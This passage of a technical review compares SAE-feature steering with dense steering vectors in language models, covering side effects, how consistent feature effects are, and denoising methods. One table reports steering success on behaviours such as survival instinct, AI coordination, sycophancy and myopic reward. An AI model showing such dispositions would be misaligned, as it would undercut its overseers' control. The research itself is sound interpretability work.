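| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32K features | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128K features | 0.260 / 0.222 | 0.248 / 0.293 |

Only GPT-2 small showed a statistically significant improvement on both measures, and its advantage in collateral disappeared when the steering strength doubled. Pythia improved on stability alone, while Gemma and the narrower Llama SAE improved on collateral alone. With the wider Llama SAE, both differences were favorable but not significant. The predictors still worked at that width, though less well, so a screening rule that works for one dictionary may need rechecking for another.

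These figures don't show whether wider dictionaries cause more side effects. The comparison replaced the later SAE as well as the one used for steering, so the two Llama rows count changes among different sets of features. The steering was also far weaker than the steering that makes models lose fluency or fail at mathematics. The average divergence in next-token probabilities was 0.007 or less.

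### Less strength or fewer side effects?

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan et al., September 2026) found that refusal-related features with closer neighbours tended to need less strength to steer, which at first sight suggests that crowding helps. For each feature, it measured the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety prompts by 10 percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and this strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and it was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the strength needed among the features that worked.

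On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were more closely aligned with the general refusal direction (average cosine 0.129) than the neighbours of features that were hard to steer (0.038). So pushing along one refusal feature also pushed along others that contributed to the same result. Some of these features may be pieces of a refusal concept that had split.

Width on its own made little difference to the steering strength needed. On Gemma-2-2B, going from about 16,000 to 65,000 features raised the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour from 0.39 to 0.55, but the average strength needed was 3.39 in both cases. More crowded features tended to need less strength than others in the same dictionary, but this pattern did not hold between the two dictionaries.

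Both studies are describing the same overlap. Khan and colleagues chose features for one behaviour and measured only that behaviour, so a neighbour that also promotes refusal counts as help. Duan sampled features without a target behaviour, so every later feature that changes counts as collateral, even one that a user would want to change. Whether crowding is good or bad for targeting depends on the neighbours, and on two quantities multiplied together:

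side effect = (strength needed) × (unwanted change per unit of strength)

Here are three invented features that all produce the same rise in refusals:

| Feature | Strength needed | Unwanted change per unit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Crowded, mostly by refusal features | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Crowded, by a mixture of features | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Both crowded features need less strength than the isolated one, but one has fewer side effects and the other has more. Khan and colleagues measured the strength needed and left off-target effects for later work. Duan's collateral measure is related to the unwanted change, but it divides by the total change in the output instead of the intended change. An experiment could settle the question by steering with each refusal feature at its own minimum strength, then comparing crowded and isolated features on refusals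 of harmless prompts and accuracy on GSM8K.

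## Does a feature that detects one concept also have one effect?

A decoder direction can carry content that the feature's label leaves out, but removing that content wouldn't guarantee a clean effect, because the effect also depends on how later layers process the direction in each context. A feature can be active on a single concept, yet editing it can change the output differently from one prompt to the next. Such a feature would not be causally monosemantic, which the purity argument requires it to be.

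*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how edits to features tend to go wrong. One edit may change several behaviours, or the same edit may have different results on similar inputs. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. Recent experiments contain examples of all three problems.

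### What a label's score measures

A label gets a high score if a language model can use it to predict when the feature will be active. This doesn't test whether the label describes one concept, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own scoring method and in earlier ones.

Zhang and Wang's method starts with 20 passages that strongly activate a feature, from which a language model writes a short label. Using only the label, the model then ranks three new passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and guessing would get one in six. One feature scored 0.9 with a label that names conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs. Zhang and Wang treat this as a clear general pattern, since such words connect parts of a sentence. Someone who wanted a model to use more modal verbs,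 such as "might" and "should", would probably count three concepts. The score can't show whether the feature detects one concept or three, because a list of three word types can predict activation as well as a single concept can.

A label can also score well while missing one of a feature's concepts entirely. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so a label that mentioned only Socrates would correctly predict no activation and seem perfect. Their ranking test reduces this problem by always including passages that activate the feature strongly.

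They applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and found that the features contributing most to total activation had slightly worse labels. Labels for the top quarter of features by this measure, which account for most of an SAE's activation on a typical text, scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest.

A feature with a wrong label can still have an effect that matches what it detects. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined individual features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers steered with it at a strongly negative value and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used words such as "casket". This effect is consistent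 with a feature that detects "coff", even though the label describes coffee.

Another feature's label described exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the feature was active on the word "exposure" in any sense. Steering against the feature removed the word from a sentence about camera settings. In advice on chemical experiments, it replaced a recommendation to wear protective glasses with one about pouring out chemicals properly. A user who relied on the label might have expected the change to the safety advice, but not the change to the camera sentence.

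Ronge and colleagues also found three features at different layers that were all labeled "references to coffee" but had different activation patterns and steering effects. They selected all these examples by hand, so the examples show that such mismatches exist but not how common they are.

### Detecting one thing and producing another

An accurate label may describe only what a feature detects, not what steering with it produces. Chalnev and colleagues measured what steering produces with the vector y, which records how steering changes the average feature activations in the text the model writes. They computed y for every feature in an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, steering with one feature at a time and having the model write 896 short texts. If steering with a feature produces the concept it detects, the feature's own entry in y should be positive.

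One feature was active on the names of months, but only when they followed a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Apart from two very common features with no clear pattern, the largest increases were in other features for the number two, the space before a number, the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year such as 2015.

The result makes sense because the feature is active when the model has just read a month and must predict what comes next, and a year often follows a date like "1st of January". Another feature was active on "say" and increased the activation of a feature for "hello". The feature for "primary" in the study by Arad and colleagues, which made a model write "school" repeatedly, seems to follow the same pattern. Chalnev and colleagues describe the month feature as a cherry-picked example, but they found many reasonable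 grammatical and semantic relationships among features that mainly affect other features.

A feature like this could be consistent, active only on months and always producing years when used for steering. The mismatch would then be a problem with the feature's name. Someone could use the feature to produce years but would need something else to produce months.

Two features can also detect different things but have almost the same effect. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on the definite article and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. The researchers added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to the same length, at positions in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The resulting changes in the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.943, so the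 features were nearly interchangeable for steering, which a user would have no reason to expect from their labels.

The vector y can't show whether a feature is causally monosemantic, because it is an average over many texts. A feature that always promotes years could have the same y as one that promotes years in some texts and something unrelated in others.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

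*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how consistent a feature's effects are, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. In each of up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, the rest of the model is run twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction with the feature removed. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps reconstruction error from being mistaken for an effect of the feature.

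The output of each run is a list of logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The effect of removal in context i is

Δᵢ = (logits without the feature) − (logits with the feature)

Removing a feature always changes the activation at the edited layer by −zd, where z is the feature's activation and d is its decoder direction. Only the length of this change varies between contexts, so if the Δᵢ point in different directions, later layers must have caused the difference.

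Plotted together, the Δᵢ form a cloud in a space with one dimension for every token in the vocabulary. To compare directions only, Hoang and colleagues divide each effect by its length, giving vᵢ = Δᵢ/‖Δᵢ‖, and compute

agreement = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ vᵢ · vₖ

where n is the number of contexts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ k. This is the average cosine between the effects in two different contexts. It is 1 if removal always moves the output in the same direction and 0 if all the effects are at right angles. If half the effects point one way and half point the opposite way, it is slightly below 0.

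Hoang and colleagues call an effect one-directional only if the agreement is at least 0.80. A feature can fail this test and still have a useful average effect. For example, suppose each effect has length 1 and is the sum of a shared component of length s and a component unique to its context, with all of these components at right angles. The cosine between any two effects is then s², so s must be at least 0.89 to pass. A feature with s = 0.8 scores only 0.64 and fails, even though its shared component is longer than the unique one, which has length 0.6.

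When a feature fails, the method tests for looser patterns. The effects might point in opposite directions along one line, form a few tight clusters, or stay within a space of two to eight dimensions. A feature needs at least eight usable contexts for any of these tests.

### Facts and operations

The study compares features that carry facts with features that help perform an operation on the prompt. All come from SAEs with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

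To find features for facts, the researchers used prompts that ask which country a city is in. They searched for the smallest set of features that would make the model answer "Japan" to a question about Paris when they copied the features' activations over from a question about Tokyo, while leaving other facts about Paris alone. For operations, they used four tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt:

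- repeating the word that came after an earlier sequence of words
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain words
- completing rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after seeing some examples

They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with a similar requirement across different versions of the prompt.

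The model's performance on the labelling task depends on these operation features. Removing nine of them together in one SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

However, very few features of either kind had a one-directional effect. The table covers three SAE designs: ReLU, which penalises total activation; TopK, which keeps only the largest activations; and Matryoshka.

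| Features | Number tested | One direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| Facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) |
| Facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Operations, all designs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |

Fact and operation features differ in the last column. The effects of fact features often stay within a few dimensions, while those of operation features hardly ever do. But one-directional effects were no more common among fact features, and three cases among the operation features are too few to tell whether they were less common among fact features.

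The Matryoshka SAE also had proportionally fewer one-directional fact features than the TopK SAE. If absorption were the main reason for inconsistent effects, we would expect the opposite, because Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption. But each SAE contributed a different set of features, so this is not a controlled comparison of the designs.

Varied effects are easy to explain when a feature performs an operation. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Copying may be a single behavioural effect, but the agreement score counts effects by token, so a feature that copies perfectly would fail on this measure.

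Some fact features may fail for the same reason, because a feature that helps identify the countries of many cities also has to raise a different token for each city. Hoang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one prompt, shift the associated language in another, and change the grammar in a third. If so, a user who steers with the feature should expect these side effects. The study doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from each cause.

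### One robust feature out of 22

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating, whatever the languages involved. They measured this behaviour directly, which avoids the problem of counting tokens. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B.

They searched separately in four settings that varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction. A candidate feature had to be active in most examples at certain positions in the prompt, and its effect had to be consistent. To test consistency, they removed the feature from each example and recorded the change in the residual stream at the last token. The feature passed if a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance in these changes. The number of features that passed in all four settings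 happened to be the same in each model, 22.

The researchers then either doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, and had the model translate 862 new texts. They measured the results with COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features consistently improved translation when doubled and harmed it when removed. Nguyen and colleagues reached the same count for Gemma 3. The table gives the range of changes over the four settings for these two features and for two others that also mattered a great deal:

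| Feature | Change in COMET when doubled | Change in COMET when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10 (the robust feature) | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20 (the robust feature) | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

Removing the layer 12 feature in Gemma 3 does far more harm than removing the robust one, so the model evidently depends on it. But doubling it also makes translation worse. An experimenter who tested it only by removal would conclude that it supports translation and wrongly expect steering with it to help.

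The count of one in 22 is slightly too strict for Gemma 3. Six of the other features also improved translation when doubled and harmed it when removed in all four settings, but mostly by less than one point. They may contribute weakly to the same behaviour. Gemma 2 had no such group.

The robust features are good evidence that a feature can have one effect in many contexts. Nguyen and colleagues tested them in 23 combinations of six languages, some without English. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature improved translation and removing it made translation worse in all 23 combinations. In Gemma 3, each result held in 22. The feature seems to control whether the model translates at all. When Gemma 2 was asked to translate English into Chinese, 35.6% of its responses were not translations, and some summarised the text or asked for advice instead. Doubling the feature lowered this share to 21.9%,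 and removing it raised the share to 52.9%.

To look for side effects, the researchers doubled the Gemma 2 feature while the model summarised articles and picked out names in other languages. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.021. However, the model was so bad at these tasks that its scores had little room to fall. Without steering, its summarisation scores were between 0.007 and 0.131. The result rules out a general improvement in multilingual ability, but the test would be unlikely to reveal damage.

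All 22 features had passed Nguyen and colleagues' one-direction test, although Hoang and colleagues found that one-directional effects were rare. These results are compatible because the test measures changes in the residual stream, where an edit begins as a multiple of one decoder direction, while Hoang and colleagues measure changes in the logits, after the remaining layers have processed the edit. A feature can therefore pass the test and still have inconsistent effects on what the model writes.

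### Partly random dictionaries

A successful edit doesn't prove that an SAE has found a concept the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026, cited in Hoang et al.) tested SAEs whose encoders and decoders stayed frozen at random starting values. These did about as well as fully trained SAEs at changing a model's answer by editing features (causal editing) and at detecting a concept from a few features (sparse probing).

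The comparison weakens an inference the purity argument relies on. If training had found the model's own units, and editing tests could detect this, trained SAEs should have done clearly better than partly random ones. They didn't, so either the trained features aren't special, or the editing tests are too easy to pass to show that they are. A large dictionary gives an experimenter many directions to choose from, and some may work well enough by chance. Labels have a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that automated interpretability scores don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

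Neither result shows that random directions have as few side effects as trained ones. Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning with random features on two models and got different results on each.

### Why one edit has several effects

A simple model of a later layer shows how a pure direction can have a varying effect. Suppose a neuron in that layer reads the residual stream along d and outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Removing 4 units of d lowers the neuron's input by 4, and adding 4 units raises it by 4. The change in its output depends on where the input started:

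| Input before the edit | Change in output when 4 units are removed | Change in output when 4 units are added |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | +4 |
| 1 | −1 | +4 |
| −3 | 0 | +1 |

A real layer has thousands of neurons that write in different directions, and their inputs before the edit depend on the context. The same edit therefore changes a different mixture of neurons in each context, and its total effect points in a different direction. Attention adds more variation, since an edit can change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

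Removal and addition are opposites only in the first row of the table, so a study of removal can miss effects of amplifying the feature. It also covers only contexts where the feature is already active, while raw feature steering mostly acts where the feature is inactive. The agreement scores from Hoang and colleagues are evidence about removing features, so we need other evidence about adding them.

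Adding a feature's decoder direction can have inconsistent effects, just as removing a feature can. Duan's stability measure compares the effects of adding a direction in different passages, and an agreement of 0.80 corresponds to a stability of roughly 0.89. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, even the features that Duan predicted to be cleanest had an average stability below 0.3. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, such features came close to 0.89. Effects may be more consistent when fewer layers follow the edit, but these models also differ in many other ways.

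Stronger steering could make effects more consistent without making them better. A feature that makes the model repeat "hair" regardless of the prompt would have a high agreement score. Consistency is useful for control only if the model still responds to the prompt in every other way.

The choice of features also matters, because one-directional effects may be more common among the features people would choose to steer with than among those Hoang and colleagues tested. Their fact features came from a search for sets that work together, and many had too few measurable effects to test. Someone choosing a single feature for steering would normally look for one with a strong effect on the output. Arad and colleagues found such features mostly in the last third of the network, whereas Hoang and colleagues tested only layer 12 of 26.

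The purity argument's fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule: a feature that detects one concept doesn't always produce one effect. But this doesn't show that features are worse than dense vectors, because later layers also change the effects of dense vectors. Hoang and colleagues cite several papers for effects that vary across prompts and sometimes oppose the intended direction, and two of those papers are about the reliability of steering vectors in general.

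None of these experiments measured a feature and a dense vector for the same concept in the same contexts. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis would need only a small change to do so. In each context, an experimenter could subtract a mean-difference vector for the feature's concept, scaled to the length of the edit that removes the feature, and compare the vector's agreement score with the feature's. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much agreement to expect from the network alone. If all three scores were similarly low, the inconsistency would come from the later layers, and cleaner dictionaries or examples would not remove it.

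## Do dense vectors carry unrelated content, and does removing it help?

Dense vectors may cause side effects of their own, in addition to any that come from how later layers process every steering vector. According to the purity argument, the dense vectors' own side effects come from unrelated content that averaging mixes in. Eshraghi and colleagues still gave this as a reason in November 2026 for building their direction from SAE features instead of a mean difference. Other researchers have tested the argument by looking for the unrelated content and removing it.

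### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose that humour adds 1 unit along a direction t, and that cooking as a topic adds 2 units along an unrelated direction u. If 90% of the humorous examples are about cooking but only 50% of the serious ones are, the two averages are t + 1.8u and 1.0u, and the mean-difference vector is

v = (t + 1.8u) − 1.0u = t + 0.8u

Scaled to length 1, this is 0.78t + 0.62u, almost the same mixture as the impure vector in the opening worked example. Using equal shares of cooking texts in both sets would leave only t. But balancing removes only the differences the experimenter thought of. If the humorous texts are also longer, the vector still contains the model's representation of length.

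Small samples add unrelated content by chance. If the experimenter draws 50 texts for each set from the same half-and-half mix of topics, the share of cooking texts will typically differ between the sets by 10 percentage points, which puts 0.2 units of u in the vector, compared with 1 unit of t. With 100 unrelated directions like u, all at right angles, the chance differences typically have a combined length of 2, twice the length of the target. With 5,000 texts in each set, that combined length falls to 0.2.

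*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where a direction for age, computed from examples of mostly old men, also carries gender. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less visible case, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the vector is the difference between the model's successes and failures, and nearly all the failures are on one kind of answer, the vector mostly captures a preference for the other answer, though it may look like a vector for better reasoning.

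Researchers usually try to prevent this by pairing their examples. Ong and colleagues put the same prompt into the same template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed, so topic and format largely cancel out. Multiple-choice questions are also popular because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes, they are easy to make symmetrical. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer.

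*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that one way of corrupting the example pairs had little effect on steering, while another significantly weakened it for most behaviours.

### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Passing a steering vector through an SAE and reading off the active features doesn't work as a way to look for unrelated content. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

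An SAE's encoder computes σ(Wx + b), and training fits the bias b to ordinary activations. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so Wx is small and the bias largely determines the result. To show this, Mayne and colleagues also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no concept at all:

| Feature | Activation on the corrigibility vector | Activation on the zero vector |
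|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Lengthening the steering vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, and it points strongly against feature 4888. The SAE learned a large positive bias to cancel it. Subtracting one average from another removes the shared component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the bias, so feature 4888 appears very active.

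A steering vector can also have a negative component along a feature's direction, but an SAE's activations can't be negative. For each of seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 features whose activations differed most between prompts with the behaviour and prompts without it. Between 44 and 58 of these features were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The vector should therefore suppress them, but the SAE can only assign them an activation of zero.

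Worse, the SAE may activate an unrelated feature instead. Feature 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. A vector that points 5 units against 14004 therefore points about 4.1 units towards 3517, which makes 3517 look like part of the concept. So a list of irrelevant features found this way is poor evidence that a dense vector contains unrelated content.

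### Steering with the parts

*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024) tested steering with such reconstructions of task vectors, which are average activations from prompts containing several worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Adding a task vector to a prompt with no examples makes the model attempt the task. In Phi-3 Mini, passing the vectors through an SAE greatly weakened them, and the English-to-Spanish translation vector lost nearly all its effect.

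The researchers then used gradient descent to adjust the strengths of the features in the reconstruction, with a penalty that favoured using few. This cut about 100 features to between 8 and 15, and the new vectors worked as well as the originals or better. But the procedure optimised the new vectors for the model's output, so the improvement doesn't show that the discarded features were harmful. Some of the remaining features were active on a large share of text and had no clear link to the task, yet removing them made the vectors much less effective.

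In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind split two steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into SAE features. They measured how many steered texts contained words related to the target and how much steering raised the model's loss on ordinary text. For anger, a single SAE feature gave a better trade-off between the two than the dense vector. That feature accounted for only 16% of the total feature activation on the last token of "Anger", the prompt used to create the dense vector.

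The vector for weddings was the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" in it. This time, keeping only the features that looked relevant made the vector much worse. Adding back a few of the features most active on the "do not" sentence, with a negative sign, improved it greatly, so the parts of the vector that pointed against features mattered.

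*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) uses gradient pursuit instead of the encoder. This algorithm searches the decoder directions for a few that add up to the vector. Two features were enough to rebuild a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini. The rebuilt direction affected refusals at least as much as the original did, without lowering MMLU accuracy. But the test had only 100 prompts, and the original direction, which came from comparing two versions of the model's weights, may not have been a good one.

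The results for sycophancy were less encouraging. A vector rebuilt from three features had a weaker effect than the original, though the text broke down less at high strength. The smaller damage isn't evidence of better targeting, because the steering effect was also weaker. The researchers also tried two Gemma models and found no small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering.

Researchers can also identify features that oppose the target and use them for steering. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranks the features that promote each personality trait separately from those that suppress it, and steers with both.

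Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new SAE, with only 16 features, on the differences between paired activations, so that steering vectors were no longer outside its range. A vector for medical research text split into parts such as cell signalling, treatments and clinical studies. To measure consistency, the researchers had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 responses, then compared the names. In seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset, the parts were more consistent on average than the whole vector. Some of the improvement came from the judges' choice of which parts to keep.

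This is good evidence that a dense vector can contain several concepts. But cell signalling and clinical studies are both related to medical research, so someone who wants medical text in general might prefer the mixture.

### Filtering the examples before averaging

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) clean the activations before computing the vector, rather than splitting a finished vector. They encode every example with an SAE and keep only the k features whose average activation differs most between the two sets of examples, setting the rest to zero. They then decode, add back the reconstruction error and subtract one set's mean from the other's. The SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the final vector can point against a feature.

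They tested the vectors on 50 open-ended questions per concept. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate is the rise in the share of answers that show the behaviour:

| Concept | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
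| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Myopic reward | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

Choosing the best k for each concept raises the average from 19.7% to 25.7%. Using the same k for all six concepts gives an average between 19.0% and 23.3%, and one answer out of 50 counts for 2 percentage points. There is also no sign that stricter filtering works better, since keeping 10,000 features does about as well as keeping 1,000.

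Zhao and colleagues tested whether noise was the problem by adding the discarded features back at increasing strength. Success fell, with some exceptions. But they multiplied the discarded features by up to 12, so the test is mostly evidence that a large amount of added noise is harmful, and weaker evidence about the amount in an ordinary mean-difference vector.

The filter also can't remove the kind of contamination in the humour example, because cooking features would differ strongly between the two sets and the filter keeps features that do. It removes content that differs only slightly, much of which is probably due to chance. Eshraghi and colleagues choose features by a similar difference, so their direction could be contaminated in the same way. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure fluency or unrelated abilities, so it's unclear whether their filter reduces side effects.

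Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, filter features by meaning instead. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from only 50 pairs each, and had GPT-4o-mini read the label of every feature that was more active on the positive examples. It judged about 104 of 112 features per behaviour to be irrelevant. They subtracted these from the vector and, in a separate step, added relevant features that were missing from the examples. Entropy here measures how varied the word sequences are, so a lower value means more repetition.

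| Vector | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 45.6% | 7.13 |
| Irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% | 7.02 |
| Missing features added | 52.8% | 7.24 |
| Both | 56.4% | 7.12 |

Subtracting the irrelevant features made steering somewhat more successful, but the text became slightly more repetitive. If those features had been harming fluency, removing them should have made the text less repetitive. Adding missing content helped steering twice as much, and entropy rose. However, the subtraction weighted each feature by its activation on the positive examples rather than by how much of it the vector contained, so it may have pushed against some features instead of just removing them.

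### Does the unrelated content cause the side effects?

The clearest tests remove content that the experimenter knows to be unrelated. Conmy and Nanda padded the shorter of their two wedding sentences with spaces, so their vector contained two strong features for spaces. Removing both from the vector produced more texts about weddings at the same loss on ordinary text. They tested only one vector, in an old model, but they measured damage separately from success.

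*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* plants the contamination deliberately. For ten AxBench concepts, the researchers compared a set of examples with a natural mix of topics and a set of the same size in which about 90% came from one topic. They subtracted the average over many concepts from the average for the target. With the skewed examples, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction u, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic with

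v′ = v − (v · u)u

raised the score to 0.583. The contamination therefore caused the loss. But a vector with that cosine has at most 53% of its length left for anything but the topic, so some of the fall in this combined score may simply reflect a weaker concept.

The paper's own method keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. It needs no topic labels or SAE. With the skewed examples, it scored 0.543. On ordinary data, filtering a plain mean-difference vector this way raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models.

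Tests on emotions come closer to isolating side effects. The researchers measured how strongly each vector could express an emotion while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85 out of 100. Mean-difference vectors reached 61.9 on Qwen3-8B and 78.9 on Gemma-2-9B, while the full method reached 80.1 and 89.4. In 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% with mean-difference vectors and from 98% to 83% with the full method, which also expressed the concept more often. The full method both filters the vector and changes the reference average, so filtering may not account for all of the improvement.

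Unrelated content is therefore common in mean-difference vectors, and it can make them steer worse. There is reasonable evidence that it reduces fluency and relevance, but none of these experiments shows that it causes the loss of mathematical ability or knowledge. Differences in topic and format also can't explain most side effects, because Ong and colleagues used pairs with the same topic and format, and their vectors still had many side effects.

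## Can measured feature effects be used to build vectors with fewer side effects?

Mean-difference vectors and raw features both come from activations alone, without information about how they will change the model's text. Chalnev and colleagues instead measured the effects of many vectors and used the measurements to construct a new vector for each target, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. They used the SAE to measure these effects, and the vector added to the model need not resemble any of the SAE's decoder directions.

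### A linear map from vectors to effects

An effect here is the vector y, the change in each SAE feature's average activation between unsteered and steered text. Chalnev and colleagues measured y for 50,000 steering vectors at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The steering vectors were decoder directions from an SAE with about 65,000 features, and the researchers measured the effects with a smaller SAE of 16,384 features at the same layer. For each vector they used the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. They then scaled every vector to length 1 and fitted

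ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector and ŷ is its predicted effect. The matrix M has one column for each feature, and b is a list of constants, one for each feature, that doesn't depend on x. The fit minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the measured y.

To steer towards feature j, they use its column of M, written Mⱼ:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

with λ = 1, and scale the result to length 1. The first term is the vector of length 1 with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second is a correction for what steering does on average. Mb is the sum of all the columns of M, each weighted by its feature's constant in b, so it points towards the features that rise whichever vector the experimenter adds. Subtracting it counteracts those changes.

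Neither term accounts separately for the predicted effect of s on each of the other features. Chalnev and colleagues think the choice of strengths accounts for these effects indirectly. A vector that disturbs many features raises the loss quickly, so it gets a low strength and produces small measured effects. The fit treats all vectors as having length 1, so Mⱼ gives less weight to disruptive directions.

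The more obvious approach is to use the pseudoinverse of M to find the vector that raises feature j and leaves all the others unchanged, as nearly as possible. This did much worse, averaging 0.120 on the test described below, against 0.360 for the formula above. One likely reason is that raising one feature alone is unnatural. Steering with a wedding feature also raised features for wedding invitations, marriage and visiting family, and it's hard to write about a wedding without those topics. Using the pseudoinverse also means canceling thousands of predicted effects at once, which can magnify small errors in the map.

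Here is a small example of the formula. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features, for weddings, family and filler. Their columns in M are (3, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 0), and b is (0, 0, 1), so steering raises filler by 1 in addition to the effect of the vector's direction. The wedding column has length 5, which makes the first term (0.6, 0.8). Mb is (2, 0), so the correction is (1, 0). The difference is (−0.4, 0.8), or (−0.45, 0.89) at length 1. If the wedding feature's decoder direction is (1, 0), the predicted effects are:

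| Vector | Weddings | Family | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| First term only | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With the correction | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The first term has more effect on weddings than the decoder direction does, and less on filler. The correction removes nearly all the remaining effect on filler but also more than halves the effect on weddings. For each unit of wedding effect, the family feature now rises by 0.8 instead of 0.32. The formula can therefore reduce one side effect and increase another.

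### The test on nine topics

Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics. For each vector and strength they sampled 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long, and had GPT-4o-mini rate them for behaviour and coherence. These are the products of the two scores at each method's best strength:

| Topic | Mean-difference vector | Raw feature | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
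| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 |
| Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
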